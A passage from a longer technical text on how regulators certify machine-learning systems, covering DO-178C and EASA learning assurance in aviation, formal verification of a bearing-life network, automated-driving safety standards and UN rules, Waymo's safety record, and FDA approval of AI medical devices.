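Before an aircraft can carry passengers, a regulator must approve its design, including its software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does this in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both accept compliance with DO-178C, a standard drawn up by an international committee, as evidence that flight software is good enough.

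The standard requires more evidence for software whose failure would do more harm. Engineers assign each piece of software a level, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a network that recognises which lights are wired to an aircraft's computer. The network would need level A for emergency lighting but only level D for cabin lighting.

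### What DO-178C requires of ordinary software

Suppose an aircraft needs a low-fuel warning. The high-level requirement is to warn the crew when the fuel will last less than 30 minutes at the current rate of use. A low-level requirement is detailed enough to write code from. In this case, the software must divide the fuel in kilograms by the kilograms used per minute and switch on the warning if the result is below 30. Engineers record which requirement each part of the code implements.

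They derive the tests from the requirements, not from the code. With 900 kg of fuel, a burn rate of 31 kg a minute leaves 29 minutes, so the warning must come on. At 29 kg a minute, 31 minutes remain, so it must stay off. The standard also requires tests with abnormal inputs, such as a burn rate of zero, which the program can't divide by.

The team then measures code coverage, which aviation engineers call structural coverage. Suppose a programmer added a branch that turns the warning off below 100 metres. No requirement mentions the branch, so the tests probably never reach it, and the coverage record shows that it was not run. Measuring coverage is the standard's main way to catch functions that nobody asked for. At level C the tests must run every statement, at level B they must also produce every outcome of each decision, and at level A they must also meet MC/DC.

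### Which objectives fail for a network

Now suppose a network estimates the remaining minutes from several sensors.

| Objective | Fuel program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Warn below 30 minutes | Still possible, with an allowed error |
| Low-level requirements | Divide, then compare with 30 | Missing, because training sets the weights |
| Tracing | Each line serves a requirement | Fails, because no weight serves a particular one |
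| Tests from requirements | Try 29 and 31 minutes | Possible, but weaker evidence |
| Structural coverage | Reveals the extra branch | Nearly any test gives full coverage |
| Correct code on the aircraft's computer | Ordinary checks | Mostly ordinary checks, once the weights are fixed |

The loss of structural coverage is the most serious problem. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, points out that coverage of a network can't reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

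Tests of a network are weaker evidence because it has no branches that treat groups of inputs alike, so engineers can't generalise from the results as easily. In the fuel program, 29 minutes and 10 minutes lead to the same branch, so a correct result for one is good evidence about the other.

Most of the objectives that a network can't meet apply only from level C upwards. At level D, the standard doesn't require developers to write low-level requirements or measure structural coverage. Cofer describes level D software as a black box that has to pass tests of its requirements.

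SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns produced jointly with EUROCAE, another standards body, reviewed whether the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and whole systems were compatible with machine learning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer summarise its concerns in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Besides tracing and unintended behaviour, the concerns include gaps in the training data, outputs people can't explain, and the uncertainty a network passes on to the ordinary systems around it.

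That last concern affects the fuel warning. If the network's estimate is within 3 minutes of the truth 95% of the time, designers could set the warning at 33 minutes instead of 30. They would still have to decide what protects the aircraft in the 5% of cases where the error is larger.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. EASA worked out the steps in two projects with the company Daedalean, as AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) reported. The most complete version EASA has finalized is its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024.

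Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. A neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing can serve as an example.

People first define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the network is meant to work. They list parameters and give each a range, such as a distance of 0.5 to 5 km from the runway. They start from the conditions in which the whole system will operate, then add some that matter only to the network, such as blur from a vibrating camera. The network's ranges can be narrower than the system's. If the aircraft may land in heavy rain but the network is only meant for light rain, something else has to find the runway in heavy rain. A range can depend on another parameter, so the maximum distance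 might be shorter at night. A program can count how many recorded landings fall in each part of the domain, but people have to notice if the list lacks a parameter, such as snow on the runway markings.

The next step is to write the requirements for safety, security and function. They must also cover how the system detects inputs outside its domain and what it records in flight. Separate requirements for the data address its origin, accuracy, labels and coverage of the domain, and the independence of the training and test sets.

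Developers can easily fail to keep test data independent of training data. If they split the video frames from each landing at random between the two sets, many test frames will be almost identical to training frames from a fraction of a second earlier. The network could then score well by memorising particular landings. People should therefore require that all frames from one landing go into the same set. A program can enforce that rule, search for near-duplicates and detect corrupted files, but EASA notes that developers can't completely automate some of the work, such as labelling.

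People choose the performance measures for training and the scores the network must reach. A program adjusts the weights and logs every run, so an auditor can trace the final network back to its data and settings. Applicants must also describe the training software, but they have to formally qualify it only if they want its reliability to count as evidence, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA prefers that applicants rely on the software as little as possible and check the finished network instead.

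That check covers three qualities, which Cofer defines:

- Generalisation is how the network responds to new inputs inside its domain.
- Stability is how it responds to small changes around known inputs, which is close to what other researchers call local robustness.
- Robustness, in this usage, concerns inputs near the edge of the domain.

Verifiers can supply proofs or counterexamples, mainly for stability properties. Cofer reports results from running the verifier Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, as intended, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

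EASA also wants a numerical limit, usually derived from statistics, on the error for new inputs. Aircraft designers normally aim for no more than about one hazardous failure in 10 million flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million landings without a failure, assuming one landing per flight hour and applying the rule used earlier for test miles. Designers therefore need other protection, such as a second sensor, unless the network's failures do little harm.

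Engineers then install the trained network on the aircraft's computer, often after simplifying it or storing its weights with fewer digits. They have to document each conversion and show that it hasn't made the network worse. They can run both versions on the same inputs, and a verifier can sometimes prove a limit on how much their outputs differ. If the aircraft maker later changes the processor, engineers must work out which evidence they need to produce again.

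The final steps are an independent review of the data and the learning process, and tests of the finished system against its original requirements. Independence matters because developers who forgot to include snow when they collected the pictures may also forget to check for it.

The resulting division of work resembles the one in scenario testing, with people writing the domain, the data requirements and the acceptable error, and programs producing most of the measurements. EASA (2026) proposes a similar test for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification if people or other tools fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. So a language model that drafts requirements for engineers to check in full could be used without qualification,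 but a model that decides whether test flights pass, with no further check, would need it.

### ForMuLA and the life of a bearing

In a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), EASA and Collins tested how far proofs could support these steps. They published their report in April 2023. Their example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so the network doesn't control anything in flight.

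*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers at Collins turned requirements for a neural network into formal properties. The network estimates a bearing's remaining useful life from a window of recent measurements that track the bearing's condition.

The first requirement is stability. If x is a window of measurements, x′ a slightly altered version and f(x) the estimated life, the property has the form

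|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest acceptable difference. The Collins benchmark in the yearly verifier competition comes from the same problem and has three networks of different sizes. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, the stability problems change between 2 and 16 of the inputs, by 5% to 40%.

The second kind of requirement is monotonicity, which means that the estimated life should not go up when the measurements show more damage. The benchmark checks this for shifts of 5% to 20% from a known window. The third kind is the if-then property, which might require an estimate below 50 hours whenever all the measurements are at levels found only in badly worn bearings.

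Ideally, the first two properties would hold for every possible window. Proving that directly was too hard, so Kirov and colleagues checked regions around the windows in the test set, using abstract interpretation to prove properties and simulation to look for counterexamples. Starting from a test window makes monotonicity easier to verify, because it fixes one of the two runs of the network that normally have to be compared. If the network estimates 120 hours for a test window, the verifier only has to show that no window with more damage gets an estimate above 120.

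This version can hold even when the network predicts a longer life for a more damaged bearing. Suppose the estimate falls to 80 hours when the damage indicator rises by 10%, but is 90 hours when the indicator rises by 20%. Both estimates are below 120, so the property holds. The proofs also don't cover windows far from every test window. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to show how well the local proofs stand in for the general requirement.

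EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet several of its certification objectives. The stability proofs support the objective that small input changes have limited effects, and other proofs can address robustness near the edge of the domain. Monotonicity and if-then properties help show that the network behaves as intended. Statistical methods, rather than proofs, supported the objectives on data quality. EASA's published summary gives no count of properties proved and lists the tools' limited scalability as the main challenge.

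The project shows that proofs can form part of a certification argument but aren't sufficient on their own. A network that always gives the same answer still passes the stability and monotonicity checks. An if-then property could catch this mistake, but checking whether the estimates are accurate requires data from bearings that have actually worn out.

EASA used the results in MLEAP, a larger research project on machine-learning approval, which tried methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance and visual inspection of aircraft. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, by Clavière at Collins, has since presented a way to prove limits on the error for new inputs, whereas statistics can only give a limit with a stated confidence.

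A simplified bearing network shows one way to get such a limit. Suppose it takes a single wear measurement between 0 and 1, and engineers have tested it at every 0.1 and found errors of at most 5 hours. Every possible measurement is within 0.05 of a tested one. If a verifier proves that the network's estimate changes by at most 200 hours per unit of wear, and engineers know that the bearing's true life changes no faster, then the error changes by at most 400 hours per unit, or 20 hours over a distance of 0.05. The error is therefore never more than 25 hours. A network with ten measurements would need 11¹⁰ tests, or about 26 billion, to cover a grid with the same spacing. The limit also depends on how fast the true life of a bearing can change with wear, which the verifier can't establish.

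### The rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU AI Act. They contain general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. They apply to systems that assist people or cooperate with them, but not to more autonomous ones.

The proposal doesn't yet adapt these specifications to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as a first step, with a second proposal planned for 2026 that will apply the general framework to areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control. This is a large job, since EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend.

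By 10 September 2026, the public comment period had closed, but EASA had not yet published its replies or the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June, EASA also published a draft of its next guidance paper, which extends to advanced automation and reinforcement learning. None of this is binding yet, and in the meantime EASA handles individual applications through special conditions based on its guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only networks trained on labelled examples before use, and none at level A or B.

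SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, that is meant to fill the gap in DO-178C. Its first edition covers networks up to level C that are trained on labelled examples and don't change in use. It leaves out security and human factors.

The standard is late. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked examples are not due until June 2027, so the first applicants may have to interpret the standard without them.

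The FAA has started from individual projects instead. Its 2024 roadmap sets out principles rather than detailed rules. Applicants should use existing processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and begin with functions that can do little harm. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing during use. At first it will approve only learned systems. It also holds designers responsible for what their systems do, and warns against treating AI as if it were a person.

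In the clearest result so far, the FAA approved a document that sets out how Collins can show compliance for a network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose it because a bad recommendation would do little harm, which puts it at level D. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its domain, its training data and its test results. The approval covers only the method of showing compliance, and Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report that the function has entered service.

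The first European approvals were expected by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later cited EASA's AI programme manager as saying that a system for detecting other air traffic might be certified early in 2026. Neither an account of its work that EASA prepared for a conference in September 2026 nor AVweb's report that month mentions an approval. The only publicly documented agreement described here is therefore for a level D function, for which DO-178C doesn't require most of the evidence that networks can't provide.

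### Objections and replies

Bezzecchi and her or his co-authors, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, worry most about having to satisfy two different systems.

An aircraft maker that sells in both Europe and America might have to produce separate evidence for EASA and the FAA, and some argue that the extra cost could rule out machine learning altogether. They want both regulators to adopt the joint standard, accept each other's findings and run trial projects together. The two regulators have publicly promised to cooperate more closely on new technologies, including AI, but that promise doesn't settle what evidence either will accept.

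The regulators have their own objections to the draft standard. The FAA thinks it concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. It wants measured evidence about each deployed network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. This demand is reasonable because a team can follow a good process and still produce a poor network. EASA mainly worries that the standard will arrive too late to support the agency's own rules. It also insists that the standard continue to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft.

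Luettig and colleagues applied EASA's guidance to their light-recognition network. They met key objectives but found that many others didn't apply, because EASA had written them for systems that work with people. They also complain that the guidance doesn't explain in enough detail how to meet its objectives. EASA acknowledges in the guidance that its suggested methods are incomplete and says it will add to them as research projects and industry standards progress.

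Another dispute concerns the exclusion of levels A and B. In 2023 Cofer proposed allowing simple networks up to level A if their inputs are only a few sensor values with known limits, not images. Developers would have to rule out unintended behaviour by proof, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense testing. The committee behind the joint standard defends its level C limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

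Progress in verifiers supports Cofer's proposal, since three tools can now settle every ACAS Xu problem in the yearly competition. But those problems cover only a small part of what the networks do, and proving ten properties gives no evidence that a network satisfies an eleventh that nobody wrote down. The hybrid ACAS Xu design avoids this difficulty because its engineers can compare the network with a complete table of acceptable advice. Where such a reference exists, the case for allowing a higher level is fairly strong. Without one, an applicant would have to persuade the regulator that the list of properties is complete, which no verifier can prove.

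## Approving driving systems and medical devices

Aviation regulators are starting with learned functions whose failure would do little harm, but learned systems on roads and in clinics already do work where a mistake can injure someone. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and by January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. For approval, car makers argue that the whole vehicle is safe enough, while device makers test their products on patients' data against limits set in advance. Neither kind of approval depends on tracing a network's weights to requirements.

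### Faults, limits and learned mistakes

A car may fail to brake for a pedestrian because a wire in the brake controller broke, because low sun dazzled a camera that was working as designed, or because the network never learned to recognise a person holding an umbrella. The car industry has a separate standard for each kind of cause.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, including programming mistakes. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where it matters (1 to 4), and for how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (1 to 3). A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Loss of braking in city traffic scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If the fault mattered only in situations rare enough to score 2 for frequency, the total would be 8, or level B. The level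 determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the part, much as in aviation.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, including foreseeable misuse such as a driver falling asleep while using driver assistance. In the Tempe crash, for example, the car's software ran as designed. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They address known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the conditions of use, and search for unknown ones by testing. They must then argue that the remaining unknown hazards are rare enough, which is difficult because nobody can list them.

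ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It covers hardware errors, systematic errors and what ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) calls output insufficiencies, such as the missed person with an umbrella. It describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. The contents list of a draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 includes deriving safety requirements, choosing metrics and thresholds, and managing data. The document doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. ISO states that it has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so it would give little help to a team that wanted a language model to write its tests. By February 2026, 14 months after publication, ISO had marked the document for revision.

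### One branch of a safety case

Engineers who follow these standards end up with many separate pieces of evidence. A safety case combines them into an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes that ISO 26262 already required a safety case for faults. UL 4600, a 2020 American standard written mainly by Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, requires one for the whole autonomous product. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the developer must either address or show to be irrelevant, and an independent assessor checks the result. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular road test.

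Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city at up to 15 m/s (about 34 mph). One branch of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The taxi is acceptably safe in this city |
| Narrower claim | It avoids pedestrians who cross between crosswalks |
| Argument | It needs 26 metres to stop, so detecting them 40 metres away leaves enough room |
| Evidence on detection | No late detection in 3,000 recorded crossings |
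| Evidence on braking | Track tests on wet and dry roads |
| Assumption | The recordings resemble the crossings that the taxi will meet |
| Check in use | More than one late detection per 1,000 crossings reopens the claim |

The 26-metre distance is based on a response time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s². By the rule used earlier for test miles, 3,000 crossings without a late detection give about 95% confidence that the rate of late detections is below one in 1,000. If the fleet meets 10,000 such crossings a year, there could still be up to ten late detections a year. People have to decide whether this is acceptable or whether the taxi needs a second sensor.

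A good assessor would notice that the branch also has a gap. A child who steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead was never visible at 40 metres, so none of this evidence applies. The company needs another branch, perhaps with a rule that the taxi slows down beside parked vans.

The assumption about the recordings is also hard to defend if the company made them on roads other than those the system will use. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering company, argues that nobody should approve a system for a route in Milton Keynes after testing it only in Greenwich and Coventry, because roads vary too much. It recommends doing much of the testing on the actual route.

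### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. It adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and recognises approvals from the other countries. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries without such approval, including the United States. Each country then follows its own process to decide how much to incorporate into its law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US agency for road vehicle safety.

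In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185. If no more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

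The rules require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent human. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system. It must support its safety claims with simulation, track tests and road trials, and show that its simulations are credible. Each car must record safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer must monitor the cars after they go on sale and report on their performance.

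Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft, describes the safety case as the centre of the regulation. The manufacturer must define the system's operational design domain, as in aviation. Authorities can examine the evidence and demand demonstrations or more tests. But the draft had no numerical performance limits. One requirement for an automated driving system (ADS) was that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said at a March meeting that the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

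The manufacturer therefore has to supply many of the numbers, including those that define a competent driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises an amendment to the draft guidance that lets manufacturers choose how to do this as long as they explain their choice. Under the amendment, no approach is presumed better than another. Suppose one company models a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and another a driver who takes 1.5 seconds. At 15 m/s the slower driver travels 11 metres further before braking, so the second company could classify a crash as unavoidable when the first could not.

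Governments are already working on the gaps. In September 2026, Britain pointed out that Regulation 185 contains some requirements with no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Japan has proposed studying end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs lists both papers, along with a plan to deliver amendments by January 2029. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. I think this is right, because the rules mostly establish who has to make the argument and who may inspect it.

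Monitoring is easier to quantify. The European Commission presented research on simple warning measures, using recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision would do so about 83% of the time. Neither measure uses a trained model to judge risk. They could show that a fleet's driving is getting riskier, but they are too error-prone to grade individual drives.

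### Self-certification in the United States

No federal agency approves a car's design before sale in the United States. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate it later and order a recall. The law requires these standards to be specific and objective. Sidley notes that no federal regulation yet covers automated driving as a whole. A car with ordinary controls that meets the rules on brakes, lights and airbags therefore needs no federal approval of its driving software, though some states, such as California, require permits.

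Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases and verification. Companies must also report certain crashes, and in 2026 NHTSA applied to renew this reporting duty for three years with fewer requirements.

In the American system, most outside evidence comes after cars are on the road. An authority that examined a safety case beforehand might have noticed that Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers, but only if it had asked the right question.

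### Waymo's argument and its crash record

Waymo has published more about its safety argument than most operators. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the system's construction, such as a failed sensor. Behavioural hazards come from its driving, such as turning across traffic with too small a gap. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as when passengers get out. For each layer, Waymo sets acceptance criteria and gathers evidence, and people review the result before they release new software. The paper explains how the argument is structured but doesn't include the full evidence, so outsiders can't check whether the case is convincing.

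Regulators can examine the crash figures more easily. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer in which someone appeared to have a serious injury or worse. Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found nine for property damage and two for injuries, compared with the 78 and 26 expected for human drivers.

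These results are impressive, but Waymo's own staff did much of the analysis, and the comparisons depend on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported. The distance is also too short to conclude much about deaths. At the national death rate that RAND used, human drivers would average 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles and would have none about 54% of the time.

Koopman's more basic objection, made with William Widen in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), is that safety involves more than a low average risk. A car might reduce crashes overall while putting more risk on one group of people, or while breaking a law that protects them. Something similar happened in Austin, Texas, where the school district reported in late 2025 at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software that December. None of those cases had injured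 a child, so they would not have appeared in the injury figures. Investigators could recognise the fault immediately because a written rule requires drivers to stop.

### How learned medical devices reach patients

Medical regulators come closest to accepting a neural network on its performance alone. In 2018, the FDA authorised an autonomous AI system for diagnosis for the first time. The system, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

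The developers tested the system in a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and their grades served as the correct answers. The target was to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and to clear at least 82.5% of the others. For the 819 patients with complete results, the counts were:

| | System found disease | System found none |
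|---|---|---|
| Specialists found disease | 173 | 25 |
| Specialists found none | 65 | 556 |

The system detected 87.4% of the patients with the disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others, so it met both targets. But only 198 patients had the disease, so the system's true detection rate could be from about 82% to 91%.

The authorisation limits the system to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to a particular camera. These limits matter because the same error rates have different consequences in different groups. In the trial, 73% of the positive results were correct. If only one patient in ten had the disease, the same system would flag 87 diseased and 94 healthy patients in every 1,000, so fewer than half of its positive results would be correct.

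Most medical devices that use machine learning take an easier route, called 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list, makers often compare its output with expert labels on stored scans. They aim to flag at least 80% of urgent scans and correctly clear at least 80% of the rest. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices and found that 126 had been tested only on data collected in the past. Such tests may not reveal problems with a new hospital's scanners or patients, just as testing a car in one city may not reveal problems in another.

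### Changing a device after approval

Retraining a network may change its answers for some patients, and a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Under a 2022 law, makers can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the permitted changes, how the maker will carry them out and test them, and their possible risks. The maker can then release those changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan.

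A plan for a retinopathy system might allow the maker to retrain the network for a second camera. It could require the retrained network to detect at least 85% of cases among 1,000 new labelled patients, with no large drop for any age group. If the network detected only 83%, the maker could not release it under the plan. The maker also could not use the plan to add glaucoma diagnosis, because that would change the intended use.

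The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. In January 2025 it published draft guidance covering the whole life of an AI device, including how makers should describe their data, report performance for different patient groups and monitor the device in use. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on some software that advises clinicians. For instance, it no longer intends to enforce device requirements against certain programs that give a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the clinician can review the reasons for the recommendation. Software that analyses medical images still counts as a device.

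### Does medicine do without rules?

The retinopathy system is good evidence against the strongest form of Hollander's view, that people must write rules for the behaviour they want. The FDA accepted a learned system for a task that nobody could specify in terms of pixels, with labelled patients in place of a written definition.

People still chose the intended use, decided who could supply the reference labels and how, and set the acceptance limits before the trial. A change control plan adds human-written limits on future versions.

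Diagnostic systems are also easier to test than driving systems. A system's answer about one retinal photograph doesn't change the next photograph, whereas a car's decisions affect what happens next. Developers can recruit hundreds of patients with the disease and have specialists examine the same eyes by a better method, but they can't recruit hundreds of people for potentially fatal crashes. Trials can therefore replace many detailed rules in diagnosis, but this doesn't show that they could do so in driving.

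### European duties, and the place of formal proof

The EU AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include some used in hiring and safety components of certain products. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and how the provider measured this. Providers must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks, including adversarial examples. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy or specify how large a change to its input a network must withstand.

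These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They don't apply directly to cars, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes vehicle rules. EU approval of automated cars already requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios, according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex.

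European standards bodies are writing the technical standards for the Act, including one on accuracy and robustness. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. Delays in this work were one of the main reasons for the postponement.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, is the closest match to the verifiers described earlier. It explains how to choose and use formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. This gives developers a common procedure, but neither the standard nor the AI Act requires them to produce such proofs.

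None of the driving, medical or AI Act rules described here requires a formal proof about a neural network. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for ordinary software at levels C and D but doesn't require it. UL 4600 and the UN rules allow developers to use proofs as evidence, and the FDA authorised its retinopathy system based on a clinical trial. Nobody could prove that a camera network detects every pedestrian, but regulators could reasonably ask for proofs about smaller parts, such as the monitor that decides when a car must brake.
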